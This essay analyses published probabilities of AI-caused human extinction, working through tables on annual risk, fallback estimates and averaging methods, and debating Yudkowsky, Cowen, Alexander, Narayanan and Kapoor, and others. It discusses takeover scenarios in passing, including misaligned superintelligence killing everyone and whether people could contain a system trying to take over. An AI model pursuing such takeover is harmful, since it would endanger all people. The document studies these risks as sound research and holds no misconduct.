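| Annual risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Time to reach 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% | About 900 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | About 9,200 years |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | About 92,000 years |

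Even a risk that hardly anyone would notice in a lifetime makes catastrophe nearly certain if it continues for long enough, so an estimate of 99.99% is much less alarming than it first appears. With an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years is 1%, a tenth of Hubinger's figure for the same period. Someone who gives 99.99% with no time limit may therefore expect a safer decade than someone who gives 10% for that decade.

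Everything changes if the risk falls. The next table starts with an annual risk of 1% and shows the total over all future time.

| The annual risk, starting at 1% | Chance of catastrophe, ever |
|---|---|
| Never changes | 100% |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value each year | 63% |
| Falls by a fiftieth each year | 39% |
| Falls by a twentieth each year | 18% |
| Halves each year | 2% |

When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of those risks. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 99.99%, S has to be about 9.2. A constant yearly risk of 1% reaches that sum in about nine centuries, but a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year adds up to only 0.2, even after a billion years.

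Some risks that fall over time still add up without limit, but far too slowly to matter. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second year, a third of it in the third year, and so on. Catastrophe is then eventually certain, but its probability is still only about 13% after a million years, and reaching 99.99% would take around 10⁴⁰⁰ years.

The risk might fall because developers learn from experience, or because well-behaved systems help guard against new ones. It might also stay level or rise, as systems become more capable and more people can build them. Turing's theorem has no bearing on which will happen, because it implies only that the risk can't be proved to be zero for every program, and even a risk that halves each year never reaches zero.

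Other threats matter too over such long periods. If AI carries an annual risk of 0.01% and everything else that could end humanity carries 0.001%, there is a 9% chance that something else ends humanity first. For the chance that AI ends humanity to reach 99.99%, the other threats together would have to carry a risk below about one in 100 million a year, which is roughly the risk from giant asteroids alone.

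In the terms Ord and colleagues used for the collider reports, Yampolskiy's theory is as secure as anything in mathematics and the calculation is easy. Nearly all the doubt concerns the model, which was also the source of the error at Castle Bravo. Yampolskiy's model assumes that the theorems and a persistent annual risk describe the machines people will actually build.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the annual risk falls by a twentieth each year, and a 90% chance that it stays at 1%. The estimate over unlimited time then drops from 100% to 91.8%. To keep it at 99.99%, Yampolskiy would have to put the chance that the risk falls this way at no more than about one in 8,000.

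### What the ceiling allows

The table gives the largest chance of a flaw in the argument that is compatible with each final estimate, on the assumption that catastrophe is certain if the argument is sound.

| Final estimate | f = 10% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| 95% | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 0.56% | 1% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.011% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With a fallback of 50%, Yampolskiy could allow at most a one-in-5,000 chance that his argument fails. If he allowed a 10% chance, he would need a fallback of at least 99.9%. To justify that, he would need a second argument for doom, nearly as conclusive as the first and independent of it. The second argument could not rest on imperfect control and unlimited time, because the first already does.

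Yudkowsky's 99.5% is demanding in the same way. Any of the objections to the book could be right. If there were four independent objections, each with only a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 19%. If the probability of catastrophe in that case were 20%, the top of the range Hinton has given for the danger once somebody develops superintelligence, the overall estimate could be at most 85%.

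That result depends on the fallback, f. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a higher one because they believe that most ways of being wrong about superintelligence would leave people no safer. If f is 90%, a 19% chance of a flaw lowers the ceiling only to 98%. Soares's 95% is below that ceiling, but 99.5% is still ruled out.

A confidence of 90% is much easier to defend. Someone who holds it can allow a one-in-five chance that their argument is flawed if they would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% in that case, or a one-in-nine chance if they would put it at 10%. Plenty of people are that sure of a contested argument they have studied for years, and some of them are right. To bring such a person down to 20%, critics have to show that one of the argument's steps is probably false, because appealing to model uncertainty isn't enough.

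### With the "if" and without it

The estimates for Yudkowsky and Soares depend on somebody building superintelligence. The overall probability is the conditional estimate multiplied by the chance that somebody does, plus whatever risk remains if nobody does. Leaving out that remaining risk, a conditional 95% becomes 86% overall if the chance of building superintelligence with present methods is 90%, 48% if the chance is 50%, and 14% if it is 15%. A person who fully accepted the book could therefore give the same overall estimate as Hinton if they expected governments to stop development in time.

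Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, but much less sure that it will be built. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* says their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the claim in its title as an easy call but argues only that humanity might plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods. The last part of the book describes how countries could agree not to build it, and recalls that they have dealt with dangers such as the damage to the ozone layer. The MIRI researcher who wrote the essay dislikes p(doom) partly because a single number mixes up how dangerous the technology is with how likely people are to refrain from building it.

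Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom). In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he suggests that people instead tell each other the minimum that governments would have to do to prevent extinction. Newspapers still print the number, usually without the condition attached to it. If the 99.5% he gave the reporter were an overall probability, it would leave at most a one-in-200 chance that any ban, delay or failure of the technology saves humanity, even though he and Soares are campaigning for a ban.

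## The claim that uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the future of AI is so uncertain that every specific outcome is unlikely, including extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can't predict the path AI will take, but they think people can predict where it will lead.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

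Cowen writes that most Americans alive today have lived "outside of history", in a long period without radical technological change, and that AI will end that period. His main comparison is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this, and Cowen thinks nobody today can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" instead of trying to rebut arguments for doom step by step, and calls extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

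He also argues that people who study the subject grow pessimistic because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a good future would work. The future therefore looks worse the longer people argue about it. This is a fair reason to raise q, the chance that an argument for catastrophe is flawed, since some of these arguments may persuade people mainly because the ending is easy to picture.

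Cowen's agnosticism amounts to setting q close to 100% for every detailed argument about AI's long-term effects. The estimate then moves almost all the way to the fallback, f, which he describes only as "distant". If f is 0.1%, extinction is a distant possibility, but if f is 10%, Cowen roughly agrees with Hinton. Distrusting the arguments doesn't help us choose between these values, because f is the probability that remains once the arguments are set aside.

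Cowen has a separate argument for going ahead with AI. Critics ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway. He also argues that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and he would rather see America lead in AI than China. He supports work on alignment and has helped to fund it.

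But this comparison depends on the risk from AI itself, which he declines to estimate. Suppose other threats carry a 5% risk of catastrophe this century, and AI would cut that to 2%. If AI itself carries a 1% risk, going ahead lowers the total from 5% to about 3%. If AI carries a 10% risk, going ahead raises the total to about 12%.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, whose 2010 essay dealt with confidence inside and outside an argument, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, and to conclude that it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he also expected humanity to survive. But he objected to the reasoning, and looked for a version of it that would work.

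One version of the claim relies on base rates. Very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the chance of an AI catastrophe is low unless somebody has strong evidence that AI is different. But there is no base rate for machines more capable than people, just as there is none for alien starships. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting such a ship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would conclude that it was safe.

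People can still compare AI with past events, but different comparisons give very different estimates. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has caused human extinction, which suggests a rate near 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, which suggests a rate near 100%. Both comparisons are loose, because no earlier invention could make plans of its own, and *Homo habilis* didn't design its successor and couldn't have trained it to be friendly. Anyone who prefers one comparison needs a reason, and Cowen hadn't given one.

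Another version of the claim relies on counting possible outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, share their technology, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. If someone lists 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, the chance seems to be 1%, and listing more than 200 would bring it below 0.5%. Alexander objects that the items on such a list are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

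The same method can also produce a high estimate. If we split the one deadly outcome into 50 ways the aliens might kill everyone and keep the 99 harmless outcomes, the list has 149 items, 50 of them deadly. The estimated chance of extinction rises from 1% to about 34%, though nobody has learned anything about the aliens. Pessimists sometimes use this method to support their view, pointing out that most possible arrangements of matter contain no people.

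The last version treats anything unproven as having a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans, although nobody had yet studied whether it did. In such a case people have to make their best guess, which should seldom be zero.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He says you should give 50% to a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But if somebody tells you that bloxors are greeblic, plumful or neither, the same ignorance seems to support one in three. The 50% depends on dividing the possibilities into two, much as Cowen's low figure may depend on dividing them into many. Alexander doesn't use 50% for AI, and says he reached his 33% by thinking about the question at length. Neither of them can get a value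 of f from ignorance.

### Cowen asks for a model

Cowen replied, and Alexander responded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, part of the dispute was about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay. Cowen made his complaint about the other side more specific in April 2023, when he asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), for a paper in a leading scientific journal with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. If the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, somebody should surely be able to model how it would happen. He asked GPT-4 and a number of people who ought to know, and none of them could name such a paper. He had looked at Carlsmith's report, among other works, and said it didn't come close.

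Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, and he knew of only one such paper that had passed peer review. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish the idea that AI might seek power as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought people who found the hypothesis credible would want it investigated whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

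Cowen accepted that the missing paper didn't show the claims to be wrong. Its absence is still some evidence against them, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the paper was to exist. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody would have published a convincing model by 2023 if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 10% chance if it isn't, because some wrong models are convincing. The lack of such a model then lowers Alexander's estimate from 33% to about 21%. If the danger comes from machines that nobody has built and is hard to model, both chances are small and the estimate barely changes. Cowen also didn't produce a model showing that the risk is low.

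Cowen's request for a published model also fits awkwardly with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee these futures, a model of them shouldn't persuade anyone. His position makes more sense if he starts from a low fallback estimate and thinks only an unusually reliable argument should move people away from it. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarizes his view that worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying, "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". A person may have good reasons for such a low estimate, but the unpredictability of technology isn't one of them.

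By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They had told him to buy shares in Nvidia, and he had done well out of it. Their success is evidence that they understood how fast AI would grow, but like the forecasts of test scores, it is little evidence about whether people can control AI. Market prices can't settle that question either, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

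### How an estimate of 19% became 1.6%

A more mathematical argument for a low number came from an essay entered in a 2022 contest. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. The essay estimated the risk from an out-of-control AGI at 1.6% by accounting for people's uncertainty about each step toward catastrophe, a method it borrowed from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens.

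The essay used a chain of steps much like Carlsmith's, starting from the point where AGI exists. Forty-two readers of online forums about AI and forecasting gave probabilities for the steps, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each step, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Multiplying the typical answer for each step had given 18.7%.

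The results cluster at the low end because a low answer has more effect on a product than a high one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%. Raising another to 100%, the highest answer possible, brings the product back up to only 1.3%.

The ordinary average of the 5,000 results was still close to the Future Fund's 15%. The essay got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of their odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

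### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose there are only two possibilities. In one world AI is easy to control and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. In the other it is hard to control and the chance is 40%. Nobody knows which world this is, and the two are equally likely. The law of total probability, which also gives the correction for a flawed argument, then requires the ordinary average:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.05%

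The geometric mean is:

√(0.001 × 0.4) = 0.02, or 2%

The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. Among 1,000 civilisations in this position, half in each kind of world, we would expect about 200 catastrophes in the dangerous half and perhaps one in the other, so the right answer is about 20%. An insurer who set premiums by the geometric mean would collect about a tenth of what it paid out.

The next table keeps the dangerous world at 40% and changes the safer one.

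| Risk in the safer world | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 20.05% | 2% |
| 0.00001% | 20.00% | 0.02% |

Moving from the second row to the third barely changes anyone's safety, because the safer world was already very safe, but the geometric mean falls a hundredfold. If the risk in the safer world were exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, however dangerous the other world was. The essay avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%.

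A geometric mean would also raise very low estimates much less than an arithmetic mean does. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a 10% fallback estimate, an arithmetic mean raises Thorstad's 0.00002% to about 1%. A geometric mean with the same weights would raise it only to about 0.00007%.

### When a geometric mean makes sense

Geometric averaging is easier to defend for combining the opinions of several forecasters. Two forecasters who give 0.1% and 40% are both trying to judge the same evidence, and either or both may have judged it badly. They aren't describing two worlds, one of which must be real. No law of probability determines how to combine their answers, so people choose a method for its useful properties.

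Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether you combine forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose new evidence should double everyone's odds. Combining the two forecasts geometrically gives 2.5% before the evidence and 4.9% after it, whichever step comes first. With the ordinary average, combining first and then doubling the odds gives 33%, while doubling each forecaster's odds first and then averaging gives 29%.

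So the essay could reasonably have taken a geometric mean of its respondents' overall estimates to summarize what they collectively believed. But the 5,000 results were random mixtures of different people's answers, not anyone's forecasts, and the essay described them as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. The ordinary average is the right way to combine the risks of possible worlds. A reader who thinks one of the forecasters is right, but doesn't know which, should also use the ordinary average.

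Mixing the answers can also lower the average. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the computer mixes their answers, the four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. People who expect alignment to be hard may well also expect a rogue system to be hard to stop. The essay's author admitted that the method works badly when answers are linked in this way.

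The essay discouraged readers from concentrating on the 1.6% and treated the spread of the results as more important, which seems right. In the example with two worlds, 20% is the correct probability, but the risk is 0.1% in one world and 40% in the other. Finding out which world we are in would move the estimate to one of those figures, and they call for very different policies. Giving up many of AI's benefits for safety might be worth it in the dangerous world but would be a waste in the safe one. The essay therefore recommended spending more on finding out which world we are in, and its results suggested that the most informative thing to study was whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over.

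### Unreliable is different from low

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both 1.6% and 20% as guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. The first two are to estimate a rate from past cases, as car insurers do, and to calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Asteroid forecasts can use both. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no such theory. That leaves the third way, the forecaster's own judgment, which a sceptic could accept only if the forecaster had a good track record.

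They then argue that no track record could be good enough. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet the two will score almost the same, because they differ only on events that rarely happen. Reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who underestimates rare events can suffer a huge penalty when one happens, so cautious forecasters have a reason to overestimate them.

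This is a good argument against using past scores to favor a forecaster's 1% over somebody else's 0.0001%, but it supports neither number. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that when a forecaster's belief is spread over a wide range, the median may describe it better than the mean that scoring rules reward. But a median can mislead in the same way as a geometric mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 40%, the median is 1%, while the probability of catastrophe is 13.7%.

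Their essay also contains an objection to the correction. They write that no one can learn from a model how likely it is to be mistaken (q), or how large the risk is if it is mistaken (f). Both values are indeed guesses, and the formula can only show whether a person's guesses are consistent with one another.

Much of their case concerns politics more than probability. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify their risk estimates. Someone who privately puts the risk at 10% could agree with that. For the same reason, they examine only reasons forecasts might be too high, such as the possibility that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They say that the reasons to suspect underestimates are less persuasive and outside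 the scope of their essay.

In places, though, they seem to treat the risk as low. They say the superforecasters' figures may be "vast overestimates". When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% as optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction.

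The first commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, the commenter writes, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter thinks these policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

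The objection is strong but not decisive, because people can know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver who has no idea how likely a crash is can still be sure that a seat belt makes death less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a similar argument about restrictions, for instance that restrictions would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and fewer people able to defend against it. Supporters of restrictions can likewise argue that a slower pace gives researchers more time. Choosing between these arguments requires judging which effect is larger, and the evidence for that judgment is no better than the evidence for the forecasts.

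In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller position, that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society over decades while people remained in control, and they wanted governments to make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty about the risks. They warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. Their position, unlike the claim that forecasts are unreliable, is a reason to think the risk is low, but like any such reason it could be wrong. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 10%, the risk is at least 1%.

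### What past inventions can support

Cowen's distrust of long arguments counts against very high estimates, since doubt moves an estimate toward the fallback. Suppose somebody gives a 50% chance that the case for doom is flawed and would fall back on 1% if it is. An estimate of 99.5% then falls to about 50%. To get it below 10%, they would have to put the chance of a flaw above 91%. But anyone who distrusts arguments about AI's future should distrust the reassuring ones too, and the same 50% doubt raises Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% to 0.5%.

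The record of past technologies is this camp's best support for a low fallback estimate. Laplace's rule of succession can turn that record into a rough probability. The rule assumes that every possible rate of catastrophe was equally likely before any cases were seen. After n cases without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next case is then 1/(n+2). For a hundred past technologies without a catastrophe, that is about 1%, which is well above zero but well below most published estimates.

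Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a new invention will kill everyone from the number of past inventions that did not, so the estimate depends on which inventions are counted. Counting a thousand gives 0.1%. But most inventions, such as the wheel, could never have killed everyone, and their safety is little evidence about dangerous machines. If only three inventions were ever capable of it, the rule gives 20%, which mainly reflects its starting assumption. The record is also biased because nobody could look back on an invention that had wiped out humanity, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider reports.

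The same rule applies to Alexander's other comparison. A dozen replacements in a dozen cases give a 93% chance of replacement in the next case. Someone who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and gives a 10% chance that it belongs with the successor species, gets a fallback of about 10%. Someone who is 99% sure gets about 2%. A fallback well below 1% would require strong evidence that AI will remain a tool like other inventions, and the unpredictability of new technology makes that harder to be sure of.

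## The claim that uncertainty makes catastrophe more likely

Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do, and he calls extinction a distant possibility. Other people see the same ignorance as a reason to worry more. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity, argued that a risk that looks tiny may be much larger because the experts could have misjudged it. Others argue that ignorance is a reason for more worry when a project is likely to fail anyway, or that mistakes about a hard engineering problem usually make it harder to solve.

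### Bostrom's small risks

Bostrom's argument, from his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restates a point that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made about the collider reports. They argued that when an analysis finds an extremely small risk, most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Bostrom credits them, so his passage isn't independent support for the point.

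The share of the corrected estimate that comes from a possible flaw is:

qf / ((1−q)m + qf)

The table sets both the chance of a flaw (q) and the fallback probability (f) at 10%.

| Reported estimate (m) | Corrected estimate | Share from a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 1.0% | 99.998% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 1% |

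With these values, the chance that the argument is flawed accounts for most of the estimated risk only if the reported estimate is below about 1.1%. Between 1.1% and 10%, doubt still raises the estimate, but most of the risk comes from the case where the argument is sound. Above 10%, doubt lowers the estimate. Doubt can raise an estimate of 20% only if the fallback is above 20%, and Bostrom's passage doesn't provide such a fallback, because it concerns only analyses that find a very small risk.

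The same reasoning applies to survival. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, nearly all of the corrected chance of survival comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky sees his own position in much this way. In *Full Transcript*, a February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, a host asks him what a good outcome would look like, and he replies, "It looks like me being wrong." But he doesn't think his being wrong would help much.

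### Alice and Bob

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes "default-success" scenarios, where accidents are rare and usually require several failures at once, from "default-failure" scenarios, where accidents are normal. Aviation became a default-success case after decades of work, and a crash may now require bad weather, a communication failure and a pilot who misuses a checklist. A new computer program is a default-failure case. It usually crashes the first time somebody runs it, and fixing the first bug doesn't help if a second would have crashed it anyway. According to the post, default failure occurs when people try something for the first time or face a competent opponent, and AGI involves both.

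The post then describes an imagined argument between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks people are on course to build AGI without knowing how to control it or how to persuade one another not to build it. Alice's estimate is high because every plausible scenario Alice can think of ends in an AI takeover. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so Alice's estimate should be lower. The post's author had recently seen this dispute with Bob at 0.5% and Alice at about 10%, and also with Bob at 10% and Alice at 90%, so someone who says 10% could be on either side, depending on the other person's estimate.

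The post argues that Alice and Bob are equally unsure about the future and that their real disagreement is about whether AI fails by default. In the formula, this means they agree on q and disagree on f. Suppose both accept that catastrophe is 99% likely if Alice's argument is sound. The table gives the fallbacks that would produce each dispute.

| Dispute | Chance of a flaw, for both | Bob's fallback | Alice's fallback |
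|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.5% against 10% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The first row fits the post's diagnosis well. Alice and Bob can both think the argument is probably flawed and still end up 80 percentage points apart. The second row is less natural, because Alice must be almost sure the argument is wrong. If Alice also used a fallback of 0.1%, a 90% chance of a flaw would produce the 10% estimate. Alice and Bob would then disagree only about how reliable the argument is, as Bob said.

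The post also claims that, starting from a risk near zero, 90% isn't much harder to reach than 10%. This is roughly true if "harder" means needing more evidence, since moving from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111 and moving from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81. But the two estimates require very different amounts of trust in the argument. With a fallback of 0.1%, Alice can estimate 10% even if she thinks the argument has a 90% chance of being flawed, but to estimate 90% she can give it only about a 9% chance of being flawed.

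### What supports "fails by default"

One commenter on the post couldn't see how to conclude that failure is the default without a model of AI. Bob doubts the usual model, in which a mistake in training produces a superintelligence with a more or less random goal. The author replied that the conclusion does depend on such details, and agreed that the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic.

This is a serious problem for a high fallback. If Alice sets f at 89% because misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and the flaw turns out to be in that claim, her reasoning is circular.

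It isn't circular if the flaw is somewhere else, so Alice has to consider which mistakes are likely. Another commenter compares AI to an enormous bomb that somebody might build from a hypothetical chemical. The uncertainty is about whether anyone can make or store the chemical and whether it reacts at all, not about whether the bomb would be easy to defuse. Other commenters suggest possible equivalents for AI. AI systems might not pursue plans consistently, extra intelligence might bring little extra power beyond a certain level, or even very capable systems might be easy to align.

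The fallback, f, is an average over the mistakes Alice could have made, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose catastrophe is still 95% likely if Alice is wrong only about details, such as what the first AGI will look like, but 5% likely if Alice is wrong about a central premise. Then f is 86% if there is a 90% chance that the mistake concerns only details, and 23% if that chance is 20%.

However, a mistake about details arguably isn't a flaw, since a model only has to be accurate enough for the question at hand. The post's safety researcher, who thinks their own model is almost certainly wrong but still ends up at 90%, is mostly thinking of mistakes that wouldn't overturn the conclusion. If we count only mistakes that would, the researcher is making an ordinary confident claim that the argument probably contains none, and Bob can challenge that claim.

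The post's advice to be uncertain about particular things instead of about everything is sound. Not knowing what the first AGI will be able to do makes the author more pessimistic, because a safety plan that assumes particular abilities will probably fail. Not knowing whether governments will restrict the training of large models makes the author more optimistic than being sure they will do nothing. The researcher's drop from 99% to 90% also comes from specific lucky possibilities. For example, regulation might provide about ten more years, and better tools for examining AI might produce convincing evidence of danger and draw more scientists into safety work.

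To avoid circularity, Alice needs evidence for default failure that doesn't come from the disputed model. Assuming a competent opponent doesn't provide that evidence, because an AI works against its developers only if training has already gone wrong. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to the Bankless interview. He argues that hackers adapt to whatever defence a company uses, but nothing comparable happens when developers train an AI to have good values, so using a method that works 99% of the time doesn't make it stop working.

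A comment under *Transcript*, which covers a follow-up session with Yudkowsky, argues more generally that almost all sets of actions fail to produce the outcome an engineer wants. That is true of actions chosen at random, but engineers don't choose at random. The post's example is the people who said in February 2020 that covid had about a 90% chance of becoming a disaster. They were right, although they got many details wrong. But they knew about earlier pandemics and could see cases rising, and anyone equally confident about SARS in 2003 would have been mistaken. The record of first attempts in engineering is probably Alice's best independent evidence.

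### Yudkowsky's rocket

In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky says he is certainly wrong about something, but that humanity needs him to be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier. He says it isn't surprising when people make a mistake building their first rocket, but it would be surprising if the mistake "causes the rocket to go twice as high on half the fuel" they expected. He also compares AI developers to programmers who write an operating system while doubting that computer security is very hard. He thinks such programmers have practically no chance of making the system secure.

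Yudkowsky does accept that he could still be wrong in a way that makes the problem much easier than it looks, and he told the hosts that he would keep working for that reason. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from September 2021, he calls such an error a "positive model violation", or a miracle, and says he wants to set up trustworthy research teams that could take advantage of one.

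Pope, whose own estimate of doom was around 5%, thinks the rocket comparison confuses an engineer who says the rocket will fly with an outside critic who says it will crash. If the engineer is wrong about something, the rocket is less likely to fly, but if the critic is wrong, it is more likely to. Pope sees Yudkowsky as the critic. As far as Pope can see, Yudkowsky should become gloomier on discovering his own errors only if he had started with something like a one-in-a-million chance of survival and then found arguments that raised it to one in 10,000.

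Doubt about a model raises an estimate only if the fallback estimate is higher. A developer who puts the risk at 5%, but sees a 10% chance that their model is flawed and would fall back to 50% if it were, should raise the estimate to 9.5%. On the same assumptions, Yudkowsky's 99.5% should fall to just under 95%. Pope accepts that the remark may have been about optimists, and if so, he has little objection to it apart from its use of rockets as the analogy.

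First launches of rockets give a fallback of about that size. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) counts the first orbital launches of 48 families of rocket, of which 25 succeeded, two partly succeeded and 21 failed. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* gives a 50% loss rate for the first flights of brand-new rockets since 1990, though only three of the ten since 2000 had failed. The engineers were surely wrong about something in nearly all of these rockets, yet about half of the launches succeeded. Many mistakes do no harm because the design has some margin for error.

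A writer in The Space Review objected that the earliest launches are a poor guide to modern ones, because hardly anyone knew how to build a rocket then. For AI, the early launches may be the better comparison, since nobody has built a superintelligence. But even the early record is mixed. Vanguard failed on its first attempt to reach orbit, while the rocket that carried Sputnik succeeded.

People have also been wrong about AI in both directions, expecting problems to be easier or harder than they were. Yudkowsky recalls that the field's founders, who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, hoped ten researchers could make substantial progress on problems such as language in two months, but it took about 70 years. Pope replies that learning theorists once had good reasons to think very large neural networks would just memorise their training data, and they were wrong. Yudkowsky had also assumed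 that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other, couldn't have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had worked within a day.

One of Yudkowsky's forecasts shows how hard it can be to tell whether a mistake about AI makes catastrophe more or less likely. In the 2021 chat, he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a program that learns to play games, than like the language model GPT-3, which he said didn't scale. Language models then improved enormously and became the basis of the leading AI systems. This may have helped safety, since such models do some of their reasoning in English, which people can read, but it may also have brought dangerous systems closer.

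### When mistakes really are lopsided

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes the conditions that make mistakes especially damaging: the project is new, nobody can reach it to repair it, and a bad enough failure leaves no second try. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had fully reproduced.

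A mistake in a finely tuned machine will seldom improve it. But somebody judging in advance whether a machine can work may be too pessimistic. They may notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft, and fail to imagine that somebody will invent better heat shields.

Whether doubt should raise someone's estimate also depends on whether they expected the plan to work. Suppose developers have time for 10 years' worth of safety research, and catastrophe follows if the problem needs more. An optimist's best guess is that it needs 8 years, and a pessimist's is 12. The errors in their guesses follow a bell curve, and the table shows the chance of catastrophe each would estimate for different standard deviations (the typical size of an error).

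| | Typical error of 2 years | Typical error of 4 years | Typical error of 4 years, and the work takes 2 years longer than guessed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| Pessimist | 84% | 69% | 84% |

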